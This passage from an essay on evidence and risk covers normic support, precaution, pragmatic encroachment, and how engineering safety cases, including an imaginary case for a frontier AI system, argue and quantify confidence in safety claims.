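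Smith argues that the difference is whether an error would need explaining. If the screen looks blue to Bruce but is not, something must explain the mistake, but if the generator picked red, no special explanation is needed, because every number was equally likely. Smith says that evidence gives a claim "normic support" when the claim would normally be true given that evidence, so that its falsehood would require an explanation. More formally, he ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, and evidence normically supports a claim if the claim is true in all the most normal worlds where the evidence holds. He proposes that no belief is justified without such support.

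This condition rules out the belief that a particular lottery ticket will lose, since a win would need no explanation. It still allows most everyday beliefs. A plane crash would call for an explanation, so a passenger can be justified in believing that her plane will not crash. Littlejohn and Dutant (2020), in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, give another case in which the view is attractive. Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one did not. Many people would not punish a prisoner picked at random, although he is 99% likely to be guilty, but they might punish one on the word of an eyewitness who could be less than 99% reliable.

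The view has trouble when many claims are combined. Smith imagines that he invites fifty people to dinner and they all accept. Each is 90% likely to come, and if anyone doesn't, there will be some explanation, such as a cold or a car accident. His evidence therefore normically supports the claim that all fifty will come, though the probability of that is only about one in 200. Smith considers requiring a high probability as well as normic support, but he also explores a more radical view on which he could justifiably believe that everyone will come.

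The radical view would be dangerous in a safety review. Suppose a plant is safe only if all fifty of its independent barriers hold, and each is 90% likely to hold. On this view, if any failure would call for an explanation, a reviewer could be justified in believing that all fifty will hold, even though it is more than 99% likely that at least one will fail.

Littlejohn and Dutant raise a different problem. In their example, a patient reads a long series of clear letters at an eye test, and the doctor then tells her that she made exactly one mistake. An error about any one letter would call for an explanation, and so would an error by the doctor. It seems reasonable for the patient to believe the doctor and to trust her own reading of each letter, but those beliefs cannot all be true, so they cannot all have normic support. Littlejohn and Dutant suggest treating normality as a condition on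 knowledge instead, and defining justification by its connection to knowledge.

Smith's argument is about outright belief, and someone who follows the proportional standard can accept much of it. Smith allows that a person with only statistical evidence may give a claim a very high probability while suspending judgement on whether it is true. That probability matters most for a decision. Suppose a regulator must choose between a design with a one-in-a-million chance of random failure and another with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a failure that would call for an explanation. If the harm would be the same, she should choose the first design, because an explanation afterwards would not help the victims.

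### Warnings and reassurances

In a second story in Clifford's essay, less famous than the shipwreck, agitators on an island accuse members of a religious minority of stealing children from their families to teach them its doctrines. A commission investigates and finds the accused innocent, on evidence that the agitators could easily have obtained. The agitators were sincere, but Clifford condemns them as he condemned the shipowner. He adds that they would have been just as much at fault if a later inquiry had proved them right.

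The same arithmetic applies to both kinds of mistake. Suppose a critic starts with a credence of 0.01 that a new model is dangerous, then learns of an alarming test result that is five times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The odds of danger rise from 1:99 to 5:99, so his credence rises to about 0.05. He should be almost five times as worried as before, but he is not entitled to announce that the model is dangerous. Now suppose a developer starts with a credence of 0.5 that her model is dangerous and gets a reassuring result that is five times as probable if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Her credence in danger falls to about 0.17, which is still much too high for her to announce that the model is safe.

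The developer and the critic may also both have motives for overconfidence. The developer makes money if people believe her. The critic has no product to sell, but Hume observed that people enjoy surprise and wonder, and so readily believe and repeat extraordinary stories. These motives are reasons to trust a person's testimony less, but they do not show that it is false.

The critic can ask for precautions without believing that the model is dangerous. Clifford thought that people often have a duty to act on probabilities even when the evidence does not justify belief. His shipowner could have overhauled the ship because of a one-in-twenty chance that she would sink, while still expecting her to arrive. Weak evidence for a warning also does not justify confidence that there is no danger. If the critic's alarming result turned out to be a clerical error, his credence in danger should go back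 to 0.01, not to 0.

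## Whether higher stakes demand more evidence

People often say that serious dangers, such as the sinking of Clifford's emigrant ship, call for a different standard of evidence. This could mean that high stakes change what someone should do given her credence, which hardly anyone disputes. It could also mean that high stakes change what she is justified in believing given her evidence, which is controversial.

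### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. Someone who takes it pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't take it loses L if the disaster comes and nothing otherwise, so if the probability of disaster is p, her average loss is p × L. The precaution is worth taking when C is less than p × L. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

p > C/L

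For example, a chemical plant operator might have a credence of 1% that a storage tank will rupture this year. A rupture would do $1 billion of damage, and a $2 million repair would prevent it.

| | Tank would rupture (1%) | Tank would hold (99%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| No repair | $1 billion | $0 | $10 million |

Here C/L is 0.2%, so a credence of 1% is five times what she needs to justify the repair. It is far too low to justify believing that the tank will rupture, since the odds are 99 to 1 against.

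The rule also implies that she must be 99.8% sure the tank won't rupture before she can skip the repair. If a rupture would do $10 billion of damage, she would have to be 99.98% sure. Higher stakes demand more evidence in this sense, but her current evidence supports the same credence however much damage a rupture would do.

If the repair only lowers the probability of a rupture from p to q, she still faces an average loss of q × L after paying for it. The repair is then worth the money only if p − q is greater than C/L. A $2 million repair that lowered the probability from 1% to 0.9% would not be worth the money.

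L also has to measure how bad the loss would be, which may not be proportional to the money lost. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, notes that a man of moderate means who is 80% sure of something should accept an even bet of $1 on it, but not one of $1,000. A loss that would ruin a company or a country should likewise count for more than its monetary value.

### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting its probability

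The plant operator can act on her credence without deciding whether to believe that the tank is sound. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid such decisions, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question.

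In the journal *Zygon*, Wavell objects that Rudner's argument covers only hypotheses that people accept for social or medical purposes, not those they accept to advance knowledge. Most claims about safety serve practical purposes, so the objection exempts few of them.

In his reply, Jeffrey went further and concluded that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and let each user weigh the consequences. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve one of them badly. Using the doctor's standard for everybody does not help, because it is too strict for the vet.

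Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so has made the same kind of value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He seems to be right that having a credence is different from accepting a claim about it. A person can be 99% confident in a vaccine without concluding anything about her own confidence, just as she can be tired without concluding that she is.

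But publishing a figure is a decision, and other people will rely on the figure. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. Jeffrey admitted that his proposal doesn't fit ordinary science very well, since electrodynamics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

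Douglas gives a stronger answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Inductive risk, a term she takes from Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She argues that scientists run similar risks long before they have a probability to report. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that they had dosed for two years with dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. In the last examination, seven pathologists settled the cases they disagreed on by majority vote.

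A pathologist who treats every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Treating all such growths as malignant may lead regulators to impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because they could recognise other damage in the livers of the rats on higher doses.

Statistical tests involve a similar choice. A stricter significance threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and reducing both takes a larger or better study. The Dow study had 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred animals. Douglas reports that a two-year study of 200 rats costs about $3 million.

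Douglas shows that the probability a regulator receives depends on judgements scientists made in producing it. But scientists can disclose the most important ones. A pathologist can say that a growth is 60% likely to be malignant, or give the totals with it counted as malignant and as benign. Scientists could not do this for every small decision in a two-year study, but they can for the few that change the result.

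If scientists err on the side of caution without saying so, the regulator may count the stakes twice. Suppose three cautious choices each double an estimate, raising it from 1% to 8%. The regulator then takes a precaution that is worth its cost only if the probability exceeds 5%, which the 1% estimate would not have justified.

Douglas argues in *Values in Science* that values may help to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but must not be treated as evidence. Neither a company's wish to sell a drug nor a campaigner's fear of it is evidence about whether the drug is safe. She also points out that serious consequences can lower the amount of evidence required. If a disease is usually fatal and has no treatment, doctors may reasonably adopt a new drug on weaker evidence than they would want for a mild disease, because patients die while doctors wait for more.

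### Whether the stakes affect justified belief

A stranger in Boston tells a traveller that the train at the platform stops in Foxboro. His word seems to be enough if she doesn't much care where it stops, but if her career depends on reaching Foxboro, she should check. In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Fantl and McGrath (2002) argue that she is justified in believing him only when little depends on whether he is right, although her evidence is the same in both cases. This is an example of pragmatic encroachment, which Fantl and McGrath (2012) define in *Pragmatic Encroachment* as the dependence of a status such as justification on a person's practical situation as well as her evidence.

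An evidentialist can reply that the traveller's belief is equally rational in both cases, but that relying on it without checking would be irresponsible when so much is at stake. Fantl and McGrath accept that the example alone can't refute this reply, so they offer an argument. If the traveller knows that the train stops in Foxboro, and knows that boarding is best if it does, she can work out that boarding is best, so it should be rational for her to board. If boarding isn't rational, she doesn't know that the train stops there. They extend the argument to justification by claiming that two people with the same evidence and preferences should make the same choices, even if only one of them has knowledge. Their principle is that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for her to have the preferences she would have if she took it as given.

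The principle has an odd result in the case of the chemical plant. If the operator took for granted that the tank will hold, she would rather skip the $2 million repair. Since she ought to make the repair, she is not justified in believing that the tank will hold. But if the repair cost $20 million, skipping it would be rational, and the principle would no longer rule out her being justified, even though she has learned nothing new about the tank.

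The result is less odd because Fantl and McGrath use "justified" to mean that the evidence is good enough for knowledge. The operator may lack that much evidence and still reasonably expect the tank to hold.

Fantl and McGrath imagine a choice in which acting on a belief gains a little if it is true and loses infinitely much if it is false. Under their principle, any probability below 1 then leaves the belief unjustified. They accept this result but say that most situations are not like this. However, for someone who regards human extinction as an infinite loss, many beliefs about safety could have to meet a standard close to the entailment standard.

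Weatherson (2005) argues in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* that stakes affect what counts as believing a claim, but not the degree of belief that the evidence justifies. On his account, a person believes a claim, roughly, if taking it as given would not change her preferences among the options she is seriously considering. When the repair costs $2 million, the operator does not believe that the tank will hold, because taking that as given would change her mind about the repair. When it costs $20 million, she does believe it. The evidence justifies a credence of 0.99 in both cases. Weatherson therefore rejects the threshold view of belief without making the strength of evidence depend on the stakes. A follower of the proportional standard can accept this account.

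Surveys give limited support to pragmatic encroachment. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Moruzzi, Romero and colleagues (2019) asked 4,504 people in 15 countries about a character who believes a bank will be open, varying how much depended on it. The stakes made no difference to whether people said the character knew. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, a study of 17 populations in 11 countries, likewise found no effect when the story fixed the character's evidence, but it did find an effect when people had to say how much evidence the character would need. These surveys concern how people use the word "know", so they can't settle when a belief is justified.

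Asking how much evidence someone needs may also draw attention to the value of investigating further, which does depend on the stakes. If the plant operator could buy a perfect test of the tank, she would pay for the repair only in the 1% of cases where the test showed that the tank would rupture. Her average repair bill would fall from $2 million to $20,000, so the test would be worth up to $1.98 million. If a rupture would do only $1 million of damage, the test would be worth nothing, because she would not pay $2 million for the repair even if she knew the tank would rupture.

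### The precautionary principle

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. This version of the precautionary principle lets regulators act before anyone has proved that harm will occur, but it doesn't specify how much reason to suspect harm they need.

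If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an option, the precautionary principle rules out every option. A new vaccine might conceivably have a terrible effect that appears only after twenty years, and withholding it might conceivably allow a disease to evolve into something worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that precautions create risks of their own, so a strong version of the principle rules them out too.

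Courts have required more than conjecture but less than proof. In 2002, a European court upheld a ban on adding an antibiotic to animal feed, a practice that might have helped resistant bacteria spread to humans. The court did not require proof of the danger, but it held that a purely hypothetical risk would not have justified the ban.

The C/L rule suggests why conjecture is not enough. A precaution is worth taking only if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than C/L. If all we know is that disaster is possible with or without the precaution, we have no reason to think that the precaution lowers the probability at all. We need some evidence that disaster is more likely without it, and how much we need depends on what the precaution costs. A regulator might reasonably order a cheap test of a new pesticide on the basis of one worrying experiment, but want several before banning a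 pesticide that farmers depend on.

Regulators may not have probabilities they trust. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimax for such cases, a rule of choosing the option whose greatest risk is smallest. Jeffrey describes it as extreme pessimism, since it amounts to treating nature as an opponent who wants to do as much damage as possible. He accepts that maximum caution is sometimes wise but says nobody has explained when. Minimax also gives no guidance if regulators count bare possibilities, because the worst outcome of every option may then be extinction.

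### Price's low bar for taking risks seriously

The worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price (2023) proposes the title of his paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for this principle. He wrote the paper partly in response to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI "doomsday". Price argues that the editors lacked the expertise to be confident enough to dismiss the warnings of leading scientists. He does not try to settle whether AI threatens human survival.

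His main comparison is with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but gave way after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

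Suppose that delaying a launch does a thousandth as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew, and removes the risk. If the chance of losing them is 1 in 100, the delay prevents ten times as much harm as it causes, on average, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, it causes a hundred times as much harm as it prevents. Managers and engineers could agree about how terrible an accident would be and still disagree about whether to launch, so they also needed to examine the evidence about the seals.

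For AI, Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which is safer than spaceflight. It has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to humanity. The comparison shows how low the limit might be, but a single flight risks far fewer lives, and setting a limit also requires considering what would be given up to meet it.

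Price concludes that people who want to set aside a warning of catastrophe should bear a heavier burden of proof than people who raise one. Criminal courts similarly place a heavier burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. The C/L rule supports the same asymmetry when C is small relative to L. If C/L is 0.2%, critics of a technology need evidence that the probability of disaster is above 0.2%, while its defenders need evidence that it is below. Banning something that would save many lives has a much larger C, so critics who want such a ban need stronger evidence. In either case, the rule does not allow critics to believe that disaster is coming just because it would be terrible.

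Price considers the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who must choose have to work with rough expert judgements.

Another objection is Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a woman for her wallet and promises to bring back an enormous reward tomorrow. If she says this is too improbable, he increases the promised reward until even a tiny probability makes handing over the wallet worthwhile on average. In the same way, anyone could block any technology by describing a large enough disaster. Price grants that this worry is reasonable and says a practical response has to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern. He adds that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

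Expertise distinguishes the Thiokol engineers from the mugger, since they had helped design the part that failed. But it doesn't settle how to respond when a reliable expert reports a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Price's remark about AI also depends on whether the claimed probabilities are well supported, because a large made-up number is no better than the mugger's promise.

The proportional standard gives a partial answer. If multiplying the promised reward by a thousand makes the mugger's promise at least a thousand times less credible, the average gain does not increase. But credibility need not always fall that fast. Someone who instead ignored every probability below one in a million could take ten million independent risks of one in ten million each, and would then have about a 63% chance of disaster.

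## Whether a safety case can prove that a system is safe

The rule for precautions needs a probability of disaster, which a single test rarely provides. A developer usually has test results, design documents and expert opinions that bear on different parts of the question. A safety case organises this material into an argument for one top-level claim. Some engineers want each step to be as strict as a step in a mathematical proof. Others think this standard is too strict for any claim about the real world.

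### How a safety case is built

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the argument steps that connect them. A step can support a claim with evidence, such as a test report, or with narrower claims, called subclaims, which need their own support. The case can be drawn as a tree that runs from the top claim down to the evidence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of such a tree for an imaginary AI system. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims are that the system would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Nobody can test a system for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, so the argument about novel attacks relies on noticing them quickly and switching the system off. One of its claims is that this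 would take at most seven days.

Three further claims support the seven-day limit: monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, the developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting one, and the system goes offline within a day of the top claim becoming false. These periods add up to seven days only if the activities follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues therefore add this condition as a side-claim, which is an assumption that the step depends on.

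Evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the tree. To show that the system would go offline within a day, the developer cites a successful test of the emergency procedure and adds the side-claim that the test was realistic. A reviewer might object that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure. This objection is a defeater, because anyone who accepts it no longer has good reason to rely on the test.

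Another branch of the tree concerns how much damage a novel attack could do in seven days. In the imaginary case, no past attack of a new kind caused losses of more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, and the developer infers that an AI-enabled attack would not either. This inference is much less certain than adding up days, because an AI-enabled attack might spread faster than any past attack. The developer therefore needs a reason to think that past attacks are a good guide.

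### The case for deductive steps

Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe in detail in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Its central requirement is that the subclaims and side-claims in each reasoning step together entail the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if these claims only "strongly suggest" the one above, either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may conceal a safety flaw.

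The seven-day limit shows how useful this demand can be. Barrett and colleagues consider the step valid once they add the side-claim about delays. But the system goes offline only when the top claim becomes false, and a developer who updates the safety case after an attack might conclude that the top claim still holds. The step therefore seems to need another premise, that any novel attack would lead the developer to give up the top claim. A reviewer who asked only whether the three claims strongly suggest the seven-day limit could easily miss the need for this premise.

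In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) gives one reason to require that each step of a safety case be complete in itself. Safety cases are too large for anyone to take in as a whole, so reviewers have to check them one step at a time. If a step has a gap, they also have to work out whether something elsewhere in the case fills it.

Rushby also argues that nobody can tell how large such a gap is. Suppose the subclaims p₁ to pₙ suggest the claim c but do not entail it. Some further assumption a should then close the gap:

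a and p₁ and … and pₙ together imply c

If the developer cannot imagine any such assumption, the step is bad. If she knows what the assumption is, she should add it to the argument. Rushby concludes that if she does not know what it is, she cannot estimate how likely it is to be false, and so cannot estimate the doubt in the step.

An inspector can sometimes estimate the doubt in a safety argument without knowing what might be wrong with it. If she knows that 3 of 100 similar arguments failed, each for a reason nobody had foreseen, she can estimate the chance that the next one will fail for an unforeseen reason at roughly 3%. But reviewers seldom have such a record for arguments about catastrophes, and the estimate does not justify leaving out an assumption she knows about.

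Natural language deductivism is the practice of reading informal arguments as attempts at deductively valid ones. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the term as a criticism, since most everyday arguments are not such attempts, but Bloomfield and Rushby adopt it "with pride". They acknowledge that, unlike in mathematics, the premises and conclusion of a safety case are "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain.

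### How evidence becomes a premise

The steps at the bottom of the tree cannot be deductive, because no set of test reports entails that a program is correct. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby 2020) recommends that the developer weigh the evidence for each bottom-level claim and accept the claim as a premise if the weight passes a threshold. The weight depends on the likelihood ratio of the evidence. High credence in the claim is not enough, because it may have been just as high before testing.

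Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what someone has measured from what the developer would like to conclude. In their example, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes during the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that these were the planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the engines needed the armour.

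The figures about bullet holes were accurate, but they measured damage to surviving planes, not the damage that brings planes down. The imaginary AI developer has a similar problem with her $1 billion limit. She has measured losses from attacks that people carried out without her system, but she wants to draw a conclusion about attacks carried out with it.

### When a developer can stop looking for doubts

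Someone can always ask for more evidence. Rushby's criterion for stopping is that the justification should be indefeasible, meaning that no one can foresee new information that would overturn it. Rushby introduces the idea with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she would lose that reason if she learned that the clock had stopped. An engineer reviewing her argument would say she should have considered whether the clock was working.

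A defeater may show that evidence is limited or that it is worthless. If a developer has tested a program on only some of its possible inputs, further tests will strengthen the evidence, but they will not help if she keeps testing a different version from the one she plans to release. Rushby asks developers to eliminate every defeater that would make the evidence worthless, and to collect enough evidence to make its limits tolerable.

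The hardest doubt to resolve is usually whether the developer has thought of everything. Many safety cases argue that a system is safe because the developer has dealt with each hazard on a list. That conclusion follows deductively only if the list is complete, which no one can prove. Rushby therefore makes completeness a separate claim, supported by evidence about how the developer searched for hazards, how careful the search was and how well the method has worked before. He denies that this is a trick, because a stated claim of completeness gives reviewers something to attack, whereas an argument whose steps only need to be suggestive does not oblige anyone to defend the list.

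Reviewers test a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its claims, and the developer records each one with her answer. An unanswered defeater leaves a claim unsupported, though the claim may still be true. For example, a developer might claim that the system can be switched off within a day, and a reviewer might object that staff could ignore the emergency procedure. If the developer doesn't answer the objection, the one-day claim is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it, up to the main claim that the system is safe, so the system counts as not shown to be safe.

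Bloomfield and Rushby let the developer leave some doubts unresolved if she can show that the risk from being wrong about them is small enough. But small doubts can add up. When a program that searches software for errors leaves questions for people to settle by hand, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such questions might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

### What the argument entails

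Reviewers can check the logic of a fully deductive safety case almost as they would check a proof, but the logic guarantees the conclusion only if the premises are true. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, compares this with a proof of the existence of God that he had a computer verify. The proof's logic is correct, but he expects most readers to want to examine its premises closely. The premise that a safety case lists every hazard deserves the same scrutiny.

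A safety case of this kind therefore does not meet the entailment standard, because the test reports and inspection records entail the top claim only when combined with premises that someone has judged plausible. Rushby agrees, describing the overall argument as inductive, with all its uncertainty confined to the assessment of evidence. He also says that only the omniscient know what is true, and that the best humans can hope for is well-justified belief.

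An argument judged "indefeasible" can still be wrong. In practice, Rushby's test is whether anyone can imagine information that would change the decision, so a team with less imagination will find it easier to pass. A team that had never heard of stopped clocks would see nothing wrong with Alice's argument. This is a good reason to bring in outside reviewers, but they can miss things too.

In other respects the method resembles the proportional standard. A safety case is either sound or not, but the evidence for a sound one can be stronger or weaker, and people ask for more evidence when a failure would be worse. DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software at a much less critical level. Someone who follows the proportional standard can use a deductive safety case as long as she remembers that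 a premise that has passed the threshold may still be false. Otherwise she will be like an author in the preface paradox who accepts each claim in her book and overlooks that, with so many claims, at least one is probably false.

### Inductive and eliminative arguments

Most other approaches to safety cases allow steps that make their conclusions only probable. Some authors, including Marsha Chechik and colleagues, go further and say that complexity and uncertainty make deductive safety arguments impossible. Rushby emphatically rejects this because he thinks the purpose of a safety case is to manage complexity and uncertainty.

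The philosopher Carl Hempel gave a deeper reason to doubt that the steps can be deductive. A metal bar gets longer in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but not if it is encased in something rigid, or if someone is hammering one end flat. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, so the law does not entail what any particular bar will do. The claim that an AI system will go offline within a day has the same weakness. The staff might be ill, the switch might fail, or a customer might have a copy that nobody knew about. Rushby replies that the developer should say in effect that "this is where we make our stand", stating which assumptions she considers sufficient and giving her evidence that they are.

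This reply moves the uncertainty from the inference to a premise without reducing it. Suppose a developer is sure of her subclaims and thinks they make the conclusion 95% probable. If she accepts an inductive step, her credence in the conclusion is 0.95. To make the step deductive, she adds the premise that nothing else will interfere, but she gives that premise a credence of 0.95, so her credence in the conclusion is the same.

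Writing down the premise helps reviewers more when the wording is specific. A reviewer can investigate "no customer has a copy of the model", but "nothing else will interfere" is so vague that it leaves almost as much unstated as the original gap did. Developers can also move from one approach to the other over time. Rushby recommends that they start with inductive steps and tighten them as they understand the system better, so that the steps are deductive by the end.

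In eliminative argumentation, a developer lists the ways her system could be unsafe and tries to rule out each one. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that people could establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false. The developer reports her progress as a count, such as eight out of ten doubts eliminated, and does not convert it into a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose own method allows for such arguments, mention that engineers have used the approach on the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from damage.

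The count is a useful record of unfinished work, and a developer who is looking for faults is less likely to see only what she hopes for. But the count is a poor measure of risk. The two remaining doubts might be trivial, or either might be fatal. If the team thinks of ten more doubts, its score falls from eight out of ten to eight out of twenty, although the system is the same and the team understands it better. Even a perfect score shows the system is safe only if the list includes every way it could be unsafe, which is the same premise about completeness that Rushby's developer had to defend.

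### Putting a number on confidence

Decision-makers may want to know how probable a safety case's top claim is, and engineers have proposed many ways of calculating this from the probabilities of the parts. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 of these methods. According to Rushby, five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, which lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted, and two used other techniques. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples that the methods' inventors had published and found that every method could produce implausible results. Barrett and colleagues quote Graydon and Holloway's conclusion that the methods "require further validation" before anyone should rely on them to decide whether to field a critical system.

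A method that fails on some examples may still work on most, but a reviewer who can't tell which kind she is looking at should be wary. Practitioners seem wary of quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases, in which 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the 12 methods failed because they tried to judge the logic of an argument and the strength of its evidence in a single calculation. They check the logic first and calculate a probability only for arguments that pass. When they wrote, they had not yet tried their own method on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

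The simplest calculation is to multiply the probabilities of all the parts, assuming they are independent. The argument for the seven-day limit has seven parts: three claims that rest directly on evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays. Barrett and colleagues give these parts illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. Although each probability is above one half, their product is only about 0.17.

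They then ask how probable each part would have to be for the seven-day limit to be 95% probable. If all seven are equally probable, each must be about 99.3% probable, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely hard to reach, and the seven-part argument is only a fragment of a complete safety case. The table extends the calculation to an argument with 50 independent parts.

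| Number of parts | Overall confidence if each part is 99.3% probable | Needed for each part to reach 95% overall | Needed for each part to reach 99.9% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 99.3% | 99.986% |
| 50 | 70% | 99.9% | 99.998% |

The parts of a safety case may not be independent. The same team and budget may support the monitoring, the updates and the emergency procedure, so if one of them works, the others probably do too. A more cautious calculation adds up each part's chance of being false. If each of 50 parts has a 0.7% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 35%, however the parts are related, so the probability that all 50 are true is at least 65%. It could be as high as 99.3% if the parts are always true or false together.

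A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety contains a mistake, so a 70% chance that every premise is true does not imply a 30% chance that the system is dangerous. If the system has a 90% chance of being safe when some premise is false, its overall chance of being safe is 97% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9). But the developer needs a reason for the 90% figure that does not come from the argument itself.

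Multiplying the probabilities also rewards the wrong behaviour, because each extra claim lowers the result. A careful developer who deals with 50 hazards gets a worse score than a careless one who deals with seven, and she could raise her score by deleting an awkward hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the remaining subclaims would then no longer entail the claim above them, so the case would fail the logical check. They always warned that the figures mean little in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparing arguments. In August 2025 they added a note that they no longer recommend multiplying the probabilities or adding the doubts for general use, because they have developed a more precise method that considers why the subclaims support the claim.

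### Several arguments for the same claim

A developer can support the top claim with more than one argument. Suppose she has two, each with a 95% chance of containing only true premises. The claim is true if either argument succeeds. If the arguments are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), so the claim is at least 99.75% probable. A single argument with 50 independent premises would reach that level only if each premise were 99.995% probable.

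A shared error can undo most of this gain. Suppose that each argument still has a 5% chance of failing, including a 1% chance of a mistake that would ruin both. The chance that both fail then rises from 0.25% to about 1.2%. A third argument with the same weakness would lower it to just over 1%, and adding more could never bring it below 1%. Dependence therefore helps when the developer needs every part of an argument to be true, but hurts when she needs only one of several arguments to be right.

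Shared errors can be hard to spot because the arguments may look different. Rushby considers a program and the answer key used to test it, both based on the same specification, which describes what the program should do. If the specification is wrong, the program may do the wrong thing and the answer key may mark it as correct. With figures that Rushby admits are invented, a correct program passes the tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. If someone first checks that the specification is clear enough to test against, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time, and the likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5.

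A developer should therefore look for evidence that would be unlikely if her claim were false, even given the evidence she already has. Suppose her tests have left her 90% confident that a program has no serious flaw, and that a program without one would pass any further check. If a flawed program that passed those tests would pass another round of similar ones 80% of the time, a pass raises her confidence only to about 92%. If it would pass a different kind of check, such as an analysis of the code itself, only 20% of the time, a pass raises her confidence to about 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby derive this preference for diverse evidence from the rules of probability.

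The same caution applies to the people or machines that supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues propose using LLMs as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for combining experts' estimates. They see it as an advantage that other people can repeat the process and get the same result. But if the LLMs have learned the same mistake from similar training data, they will agree on a wrong estimate, and repeating the process will not reveal the error.

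### Safety on paper

A safety case can be tidy and complete even if nobody has thought hard about the system. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod had a safety case, but one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, criticised a culture of "paper safety" that had displaced real safety. People involved in the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had been flying for some thirty years, and treated the case as paperwork. Clifford's shipowner reasoned similarly about his emigrant ship.

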